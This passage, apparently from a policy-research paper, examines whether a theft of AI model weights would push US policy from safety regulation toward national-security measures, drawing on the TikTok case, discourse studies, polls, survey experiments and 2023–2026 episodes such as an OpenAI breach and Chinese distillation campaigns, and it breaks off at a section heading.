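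The members of Congress who had wanted a clean break did not get one. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law but considered the security risk real, wrote to the new company that licensing ByteDance's algorithm was exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress had tried to prohibit. FDD's *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, also objected to the remaining ties. The House Republican Policy Committee defended the deal in a memo on Trump's order, saying that the joint venture would control the algorithm, the code and content moderation.

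The Justice Department changed its position on the safeguards. In 2024 one of its officials told the appeals court that Oracle had estimated it would take three years to review TikTok's two billion lines of code, and that even then a review could not establish that the app's features served only harmless commercial purposes. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, said that the new TikTok no longer posed the risk behind the ban on federal devices. It relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel, who said the company was retraining and testing the algorithm on American data.

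The device ban covered apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance, and the Office of Legal Counsel decided in its opinion that "owned" meant a controlling stake. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked this reading and suggested that the security concerns had vanished once Trump's friends had a stake. That suggestion goes too far, because a board with an American majority can refuse requests from Beijing that a ByteDance subsidiary could not. But a new board does not resolve the department's earlier doubts about the code. In August the White House budget office lifted the device ban in a memo of a few lines, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

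After a weight theft, companies might likewise use the government's alarm to negotiate. A developer could accept federal security monitoring in return for contracts or protection from competitors. Officials might then declare the danger over without showing that anyone had tested the new safeguards.

### Data or influence?

Trump's 2020 order on TikTok emphasized the "vast swaths of information" that the app collected, but it also warned that China could use the app to further its interests. In 2019, *The Guardian* had already published internal rules requiring TikTok's moderators to suppress material sensitive to Beijing. This record only partly supports the common account that officials worried first about TikTok's data collection and later about its influence on public opinion.

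By 2024 officials were combining the concerns about spying and propaganda. Hadero and Tucker (2024), writing for the Associated Press, described a Justice Department filing that alleged TikTok could gather information on users based on their views on gun control, abortion and religion. Such information could help a spy choose a target or a propagandist choose an audience.

*When Science Communication Meets Politics* (Liu and Li, 2026) examines the language of a March 2023 hearing in which the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned Chew for about five hours. Liu and Li took the nouns from the members' questions, about 38,000 words in all, and used software to find groups of words that tended to appear together. They then read the questions and labeled each group.

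Groups that the researchers connected with the Communist Party or ByteDance made up about 47% of the total weight. Data storage, privacy and access to code made up 35%, and content management, including misinformation, made up 18%. Republicans more often used words such as "Communist," "CCP" and "access," while Democrats favored "law," "people" and "misinformation." In terms of securitization theory, Republicans leaned toward threat logic and Democrats toward risk logic, although both parties asked about privacy and security.

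These percentages are only a rough measure of what members feared, because the groups overlapped heavily. For example, "data" was the top word in one of the two groups labeled as about the Communist Party, and "ByteDance" was the top word in the group labeled as privacy. Liu and Li also studied only one hearing, so they could not show whether the emphasis changed over time.

The arguments made about TikTok seem to have depended more on the audience than on the date. In Congress, supporters of the law could speak freely about Chinese propaganda. In court, the government did better with data collection, because that argument did not require judges to approve a law about speech. When the administration wanted to use TikTok, its lawyers described the device ban as data protection, which made the risk of manipulation easier to set aside.

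### What happened to privacy law

According to its title, the 2023 hearing was about how Congress could "safeguard American data privacy" and protect children online, a broader subject than one Chinese company. A general privacy law would have limited what every company could collect, including TikTok's American rivals and the data brokers that sell personal information. If concern about China displaces general regulation, the effect should be visible in how Congress treated such a law.

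The timing makes it look as if the TikTok bill displaced broader privacy legislation. In July 2022 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a general privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted on it. The House passed the same committee's TikTok bill eight days after it was introduced. A successor to the privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, collapsed in June 2024 when the committee canceled a session to consider it. The Congress that ended in January 2025 passed neither a general privacy law nor a broad law on children's safety online.

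The details suggest that the privacy bills failed for other reasons. The 2022 bill stalled well before the TikTok bill existed, mainly because California's leaders did not want a weaker federal law to override their own and because members disagreed about letting individuals sue companies. The sponsors of the 2024 bill published their draft in April, after the House had passed the TikTok bill, so the campaign against TikTok had not stopped them from trying. They lost the support of House Republican leaders two months after the TikTok bill became law. Congress had no general privacy law, and it had failed for years to pass one even when no foreign company dominated the debate.

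Congress also included a narrower privacy rule in the package that contained the TikTok law. The rule, which the House had earlier approved 414 to 0, banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive information to China and other foreign adversaries. This was a form of layering, and it applied to American companies, but brokers could still collect the data and sell it to domestic customers.

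The TikTok law may have made a general privacy law seem less urgent to some members of Congress, but the sequence of events alone does not show that they gave up on the privacy bill because they thought they had dealt with the problem. The same caution would apply to the federal AI safety bills after a weight theft. They could remain stuck while Congress quickly passed a law against the foreign thief, but the cause could be the dispute over whether to override state laws, which began before any theft.

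## Studies of how officials and companies talk about AI

Liu and Li counted the words in one hearing about TikTok. Other researchers have studied official documents, Senate testimony and company statements about AI itself. Their work partly tests the displacement prediction, which assumes that people who talk about a foreign enemy want different policies from people who talk about risk. None of the texts is a response to a confirmed theft of model weights, so they show only which arguments were available to politicians and companies before such a theft.

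### Risk, threat and adversary in 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who work at a research group on global catastrophes, analyzed 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN, and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes for ideas such as regulation or militarization and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together.

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
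|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |
| All uses of the code at the top of the column | 1,135 | 383 | 255 |

"Regulation" appeared with "risk" far more often than with "threat" or "adversary," partly because "risk" was the most common of the three. But "regulation" was also less likely to accompany a given use of "adversary" than a given use of "risk." At the rate for "risk," it would have appeared with "adversary" about 15 times. "Militarization," by contrast, was about three times as likely to accompany a use of "adversary" as a use of "risk."

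A publicized theft would give officials an adversary to name. If these patterns held, officials would then talk more about military strength and less about regulation, consistent with the displacement prediction.

The counts can't prove that this would happen. In a set of 25 texts, a few long ones can dominate the totals. One of them, a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, referred to China 696 times. Congress created that commission to advise on national security, so its members had reason to write about adversaries and defense whatever they thought of safety rules. The method also misses anyone who names China in one passage and asks for regulation in another. And some speakers may talk about adversaries because they already prefer military measures. To test whether naming an adversary reduces support for regulation, researchers would have to change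 only the wording, as survey experiments do.

### Who talks about enemies

The contrast was clearest between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the commission's report. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of all codings in the order and 3.3% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.6% in the order and 10.7% in the report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought the difference came largely from each body's mandate. Defense and security bodies tended to describe threats, while most other parts of the executive branch described risks to manage.

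They also considered whether the change of administration explained the difference, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They could not separate the two explanations with so few texts. An order that Trump signed in December 2020 on federal agencies' own use of AI read more like risk management, which gives the first explanation some support. The dates also matter because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so officials writing in 2023 had a very different technology in mind from the one the commission had described.

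If mandates explain the difference, the agency leading the response to a weight theft would influence how the public first heard about it. Security agencies already lead the classified model tests, so the public would probably first hear the theft described as the act of a foreign enemy.

Most of the scientific and technical groups spoke about humanity rather than the United States. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice issued statements that warned of catastrophic risks and asked for international governance. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Exceptions included Aschenbrenner's essay, which presented the United States and the "free world" as under threat from China.

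Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that governments should deal with AI mostly through risk management and ordinary lawmaking. But they did not reject national security measures, such as a rule requiring leading companies to protect model weights from China, which would also make it harder for terrorists or criminals to get them. They also thought the strictest safety measures might depend on alarm. Requiring developers to report test results is normal in industries such as aviation, but a government would probably have to persuade people that AI was a security problem before it could register and monitor every model above a certain level of ability.

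By that reasoning, a theft could help advocates of strict regulation. The data don't fully support the recommendation, because the study did not compare what happened after governments used each kind of language.

### What "safety" means in three places

Guo and Zhang compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China written between 2023 and 2025. Their program recorded which terms appeared together in the same 15-word stretch of text, then used these pairs to build a network of terms for each government. The most central terms in each network are those linked to the most other terms.

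The most central term in the American network was "risk," which was linked to about 39% of the other terms. In the European network it was "high risk," a legal category that triggers duties under the EU's AI Act, and in the Chinese one it was *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The terms most closely associated with safety were "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, "health" in the European ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use similar words but regulate different things. American officials think of AI as a system that engineers can make more reliable, European officials as a product that must pass checks before sale, and Chinese officials as a service that could disturb social order.

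If this is right, American officials who promise "safety" after a theft might mean technical tests by engineers, which could continue under security agencies.

The American finding rests on very little text, though. Because the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fell into exactly 15, so each seems to have occurred only once in the processed American text. The European result is much better supported, because "health" and "safety" shared 715 windows. The American texts also included Biden's 2023 order, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used as their main example of risk language. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so both studies draw part of their American evidence from a policy no longer in force.

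Other research supports the finding that Chinese officials treat safety and security together. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The government worries about falling behind in technology and about the regime's survival. Zeng warned that this could make Chinese policy inward-looking and hurt the industry Beijing wants to build.

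*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how Chinese officials reacted to ChatGPT, an American product. They feared losing the technological competition and feared the effect on ideology at home, and they responded with a series of measures to regulate generative AI. In China, alarm about a foreign rival came with more regulation, although much of that regulation served political control.

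### The race with China as an argument against rules

In the United States, critics say that fear of China mostly works against regulation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war," along with major policy documents, and traced the phrase to a 2018 article in the magazine *Wired*. Writers who accepted the phrase pointed to military uses of AI and the strategic importance of technological leadership. Critics of the phrase replied that it exaggerates China's abilities, serves the interests of large technology companies and makes international cooperation harder.

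The charge of exaggeration has become less convincing. It relied on figures such as a count of 61 notable American AI models against 15 Chinese ones, but He and Heeks acknowledged that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some leading American models in early 2025. The charge about company interests is more relevant to safety rules, but the review mainly collected other people's interpretations, and one of its sources only raised the possibility that some talk of a cold war might be "intended to disrupt new regulation." A search for one phrase would also miss officials who made the same argument in other words.

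Senate testimony gives more direct evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified a theme of "AI nationalism," the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, told senators to avoid China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Gupta used China as an example of bad regulation, whereas after a theft it would be the culprit. A senator could oppose Chinese-style rules and still want American companies to guard their models better.

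Leach selected representative quotations and did not measure how common each theme was. The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but it counts ten industry representatives and gives the total number of participants as 16 in one place and 21 in another. The hearings did not turn their chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, against regulation. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that combined licenses for advanced AI with export controls.

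*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri (2025), makes the broadest version of the critics' case. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and deal with the dangers later. Vice President JD Vance came close to this position in Paris in February 2025, when he said that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. In the same speech, he combined this argument with a complaint about theft, saying that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces.

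Abiri argued that sacrificing safety rules for a lead in AI makes sense only if the lead lasts, if regulation really slows developers down, and if the added speed is worth more to national security than the lost oversight. Abiri doubted that the lead would last because the measured gap between American and Chinese models had fallen from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A weight theft would strengthen that doubt, since a thief could wipe out the lead. But the theft alone would not settle the dispute, because supporters of deregulation could answer that a country that has just lost its lead needs to move faster than ever.

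Researchers also disagree about how real the race is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that people associated with the United States had created almost all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence. Abiri, however, quoted President Xi Jinping as telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. Both can be right, because a government can compete hard in AI without aiming at superintelligence.

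### What companies asked for in 2025

Much of Abiri's evidence comes from letters that companies sent to the White House in March 2025, when it invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The letters are fairly direct evidence because each company had to say what it wanted as well as what it feared.

OpenAI (2025) fits Abiri's description well. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. It counted 781 state AI bills that year. OpenAI offered to work voluntarily with the federal government in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. It also cited competition with China to defend training on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use all data and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." According to Abiri, Google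 also cited national security when it asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models.

But OpenAI also wanted some security measures. It supported strict export controls on advanced chips and suggested requiring data centers in allied countries to protect model weights and control staff access. It was much less eager to limit the weights themselves. "Controls on model weights—if any," it wrote, should also help American models spread abroad.

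Anthropic (2025) fits Abiri's argument less easily. The company welcomed the goal of American "dominance" but also asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, and to expand its own ability to test powerful models. It said that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the law should require developers to test for them. It also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, more money for BIS, and new federal security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI.

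Anthropic justified these requests partly by citing the danger of theft. It wrote that losing even one frontier model could "significantly harm the entire export control regime," because the thief would get a model trained on chips that the United States had refused to sell. A company might argue much the same after a real theft, and Anthropic used the argument to call for more government involvement. Its proposals for laboratory security still relied more on partnership and purchasing incentives than on legal duties. The tests it wanted would cover national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than every kind of harm.

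Abiri quoted Anthropic as asking the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment." The original sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and comes from a section about how the government buys and uses AI. Anthropic was asking the government to adopt AI faster, so the passage is not evidence that it wanted to remove safety rules for developers.

Appeals to American competitiveness can also be used to oppose national security measures. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, asked the administration to support American companies by avoiding export controls on open models. After a weight theft, supporters of open models could repeat that argument against controls meant to punish China.

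### Did the arguments persuade anyone?

Abiri called the sacrifice of regulation a dominant policy paradigm. The letters show that companies made this argument to officials, but not that it changed officials' minds. Trump had revoked Biden's order about two months before the companies wrote, so they may have been repeating what they thought the White House wanted to hear.

The argument about China has also failed in important votes. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing the race to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws after OpenAI and Google had asked for protection from such laws. Congress has not passed a similar law, as the companies' critics would expect, but its privacy bills also failed, for reasons that had little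 to do with China.

A match between a company's request and a later policy is weak evidence that the company influenced it. The White House received 10,068 relevant responses to its request for comments on the AI Action Plan, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them, so almost any plan would have matched some of them. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the finished plan's recommendations, including stronger safety testing, reflected the company's own. The White House might have chosen the same measures without Anthropic's letter. Anthropic also said that securing American leadership still required strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. It was therefore using competition with China to ask for a safety rule, the transparency standards, that the plan had left out.

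A few companies' letters are also a poor sample of what regulators read. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American AI regulations and used software to extract the evidence commenters cited. Their findings complicated the view that such comments are simply a way for industry to control what regulators know. However, the study measured the evidence commenters supplied, not whether regulators used it.

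## Polls and survey experiments

The companies addressed their arguments to officials. Polls and experiments give some idea of how voters and legislators would respond to similar arguments. A poll records people's opinions, while an experiment gives randomly chosen groups different messages, so any difference in their answers comes from either the message or chance. Most of the evidence about AI and China comes from polls.

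### Stricter rules or the lead over China

In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans favored regulation less than Democrats or independents did, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. The firm had found similar results among 2,299 voters in March 2025. Most of those voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down when they didn't have to choose between that and stricter rules.

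An older poll seems to point the other way. In May 2024 the firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters for America's New Majority Project, a group linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reported that, at first, 19% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible and 66% wanted limits. The pollsters then said that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk. They also asked whether respondents trusted the Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. When they repeated the original question, support for rapid development had risen to 33% overall, from 19% to 35% among Republicans and from 24% to 36% among Democrats.

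The two polls are compatible. After hearing about China, half of the 2024 respondents still wanted limits. Change Research mentioned the Chinese lead in its question, so its result should be compared with the 2024 respondents' second answer, not with the 14-point rise. The 2024 poll also can't show that the questions about China caused the whole rise. Everyone answered them, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested they should.

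Answers also depend on the alternatives a poll offers. In the 2024 poll, 43% thought a Chinese lead in AI was a greater risk than rapid American development, and 36% thought the opposite. In March 2026, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question for the Napolitan News Service (2026), but most of those with an opinion saw American development as the greater risk. Opinion of AI had worsened in the meantime. But the newer question also mentioned companies working under "limited government regulation," and in September 2026, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

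| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Develop AI as quickly as possible, or limit development | 19% quickly, 66% limits |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | The same choice, after questions about China | 33% quickly, 50% limits |
| Napolitan News Service | Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules |
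| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

People were more willing to accept slower AI development for the sake of safety when the question didn't mention falling behind a rival. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the effect of mentioning a rival.

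A theft would probably affect Republicans' views most. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In a Politico poll reported in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Trump voters who identified with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42% over whether safety should come first even if China developed AI faster, while 54% of his other voters put safety first. A Republican member of Congress who feared a primary challenge might therefore pay more attention to China than the national figures suggest.

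The Pew survey of 3,488 adults also found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Some people might wonder why a country in the lead would need to steal a model, while others might think the theft explains China's success.

### Support for security measures

The polls about China's lead concern a race rather than a theft. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a more cautious approach to AI, came closer in January 2025, when it asked 1,228 people about mandatory cybersecurity standards to protect advanced AI "from theft by foreign adversaries." Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports 68% support and 9% opposition, with almost no difference between the parties. Support was 64% when the pollsters included the objection that such rules would burden innovation.

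Respondents were also asked how the country should keep its lead over China, and 45% chose export controls and security requirements, 25% chose subsidies and less regulation, and 30% were unsure. The largest group thus favored restricting China, partly by placing new requirements on American companies, whereas the displacement prediction assumes that people who worry about China will want to free those companies from rules. But each option combined two policies, so the answers can't show which one people liked.

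Opinion in 2026 was similar. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported that two-thirds of 1,023 likely voters prioritized keeping powerful AI from adversaries over faster innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters a week earlier, reported that 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards over no regulation, and only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The parties differed most on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favored.

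Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support in that survey, compared with 59% for national-security testing by the federal government. The two questions differed in other ways, so the security label may not explain the gap. Still, the result gives little reason to think that officials must present safety rules as national security measures to win voters' support.

A security argument may help with Republicans, though. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters about a new AI system that national security experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat, and 81% would let the federal government delay its release (ARI, *National Tracking Poll #2605066*, 2026). ARI is an advocacy group, and the question assumed that the experts were right. Even so, these voters accepted a strict safety power when security officials would use it, which is closer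 to layering than to displacement.

Advocacy groups paid for several of these polls, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its June respondents from people who had signed up for online panels. Pollsters who recruit at random have also found strong support for safety measures. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults in which about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. The parties agreed on that but differed on competition with other countries.

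These results don't show that voters would punish a politician who dropped safety rules after a theft. Polls record what people say they prefer when asked, and many respondents may never have thought about AI audits. Their views could also change, as public opinion on a TikTok ban did.

### Legislators and security officials

There is much less evidence about the people who would make the decisions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the federal government, for a median of ten years. Between fast AI development and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. If these practitioners are typical, putting security officials in charge after a theft would not by itself mean abandoning safety. But the Future of Life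 Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all of them, about 7,300 people. Some received only basic information about the think tank, while others received a story or expert information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. Some of the AI emails covered economic and geopolitical matters, such as competition between the United States and China, and others covered social and ethical ones, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

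Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage with the email than those who received only the basic information. In both parties, expert information worked about as well as a story, and the China story had no particular advantage over the other subject. However, Schiff and Schiff measured clicks, registrations and attendance at the webinar, and a legislator who clicks on a story about China out of curiosity may still vote for an audit law.

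### Experiments on the public

In 2018 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, tested arguments about an arms race on 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that leading analysts said the United States and China were entering an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read a short news article. One article quoted a National Security Council official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

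Respondents then said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and with cooperating with China, even at the cost of some American advantages. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reported that only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead of China made no detectable difference. The control group had also just read about an arms race, which may have hidden the effect of learning about one. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (-0.05), so most people did not treat competition and cooperation as opposites. The experiment took place four years before ChatGPT's release, and opinions about AI may be harder to change now.

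Another experiment, reported in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan 2025), used news about espionage. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read a warning that China was stealing information, spying on Americans and able to attack power grids through computer networks. The experiment randomly varied whether the warning came from a nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. Respondents then rated their support for six restrictions on a seven-point scale.

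The source of the warning made no significant difference to the sample as a whole. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support politicians who wanted to ban certain social media platforms, but not when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank. Bin Oslan tested many such combinations, so a few differences could have appeared by chance. People who read the nonpartisan version seem to have accepted surveillance more readily than a break with the courts. They gave an average score of 4.73 to more inspection of social media content and 3.32 to letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security. But everyone read about the Chinese threat, so the experiment can't show whether the news itself changed anyone's mind.

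Tran, Diep and Booth (2025), in *National security versus freedom of speech*, tested media framing of a TikTok ban on 498 people who did not use the app. Respondents who saw TikTok as a security threat were more likely to support a ban only if they had read the national security framing. Worry about free speech reduced support in every group. In their own comments, respondents tended to repeat the language they had just read. After a weight theft, early news coverage might similarly determine whether existing fears about China influence people's views on AI policy. But the finding is about which attitudes went with support for a ban, and does not mean that the security framing raised support overall. The respondents also had nothing to lose from a ban, since they did not use TikTok.

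*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States, in which people judged policies with randomly combined features. In the accompanying survey, people who saw AI as high-risk supported regulation more. A theft that made AI seem more dangerous could therefore increase support for safety rules, although this correlation does not prove that fear causes support.

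### How to test the effect of a theft

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned people to read news of a weight theft. A useful experiment would need four groups, each reading a news article of the same length:

- an article about a new data center, with no theft
- a report that a criminal gang stole the weights of a leading American model
- the same report, with a Chinese intelligence service as the thief
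- the report about China, with an added paragraph saying that the company had ignored warnings about its security

Comparing responses to the gang article with responses to the data center article would measure the effect of a theft. Comparing responses to the China and gang articles would show how much a foreign enemy adds to that effect, and the last article would test whether blaming the company brings back risk logic.

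Everyone would then rate several policies separately, including safety audits, public incident reports, export licenses for weights and security clearances for staff. They would also say whether Congress should suspend state safety laws. If the article about China reduced support for audits and increased support for suspending state laws, that would be evidence of displacement. If support for licenses and clearances rose while support for audits held steady, that would suggest layering. A single question that forced people to choose between safety and security could not detect layering.

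The experiment would have to be large. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) described a study in which opposing arguments moved people's political attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. For a comparison between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that support a policy. The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The table assumes that 65% of the control group supports audits.

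| Fall in support | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 190 | 760 |
| 8 points | 580 | 2,320 |
| 4 points | 2,280 | 9,120 |
| 2.5 points | 5,800 | 23,200 |

With about 500 people per group, as in the 2018 experiment, researchers would probably miss a 4-point fall in support. But a 65% majority would have to fall by more than 15 points to become a minority. A cheap experiment of that size could therefore detect a loss of majority support for safety rules, while detecting a smaller decline would take about 9,000 people. Testing several policies at once would take somewhat more people, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

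One invented article is also much weaker than weeks of real coverage, speeches and hearings. The researchers could survey participants again two weeks later to see whether any effect lasted, but they would first have to tell participants that the theft was fictional, which might change their answers. They could not email thousands of legislators a false report of a theft, but they could ask them about a scenario clearly labeled hypothetical.

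A real announcement would allow a better test. If a pollster happened to be interviewing people that week, researchers could compare those who answered just before the news with those who answered just after. The survey would already have to include the questions about audits and export licenses, and researchers would need to check that the two groups were otherwise alike.

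## Observed responses to claims of AI theft, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has announced that a state has stolen model weights, but American officials have had to respond to several lesser claims of AI theft. A hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 led to accusations of copying, and disputes over distillation continued through most of 2026. If news of foreign theft tends to turn AI policy toward national security, these cases should show some sign of it.

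### A breach that stayed private

In early 2023 a hacker got into internal channels where OpenAI employees discussed their work and copied information about how the company develops its technology. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described this as a theft of "algorithmic secrets," the private know-how used to design and train models. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

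OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it. No federal law followed, but the hacker had not reached any weights and nobody had blamed a foreign state, so the case is limited evidence of how policymakers would respond to a foreign theft of weights. It is more useful as evidence about publicity, since a leading developer kept a break-in quiet for more than a year and the law did not require it to disclose the breach.

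### The DeepSeek alarm

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security, a website on national security law, reported that Microsoft researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. The suspected copying became a political issue only when it seemed to have produced a successful rival.

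The quickest binding responses were narrow. Within weeks, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices, mainly over worries about user data and Chinese censorship. The bans resembled the early measures against TikTok and did nothing to prevent distillation.

### The disclosures and the White House memo

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about distillation by Chinese companies. Anthropic gave the most detail, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Toner's summary. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China about signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models." Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to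 *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The government's main response came in one week of April. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against distillation, and Toner testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. The next day Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo, NSTM-4, to federal agencies. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, but named no companies.

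Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted that neither the memo nor the bill had yet imposed any consequences on the Chinese companies. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten them.

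The memo combined threat logic with a safety concern. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Someone worried about misuse could have used the same point to argue that every developer needed stronger safeguards, but Kratsios used it only against foreign companies.

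On April 24 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, according to TechRadar.

### A bill against "model theft"

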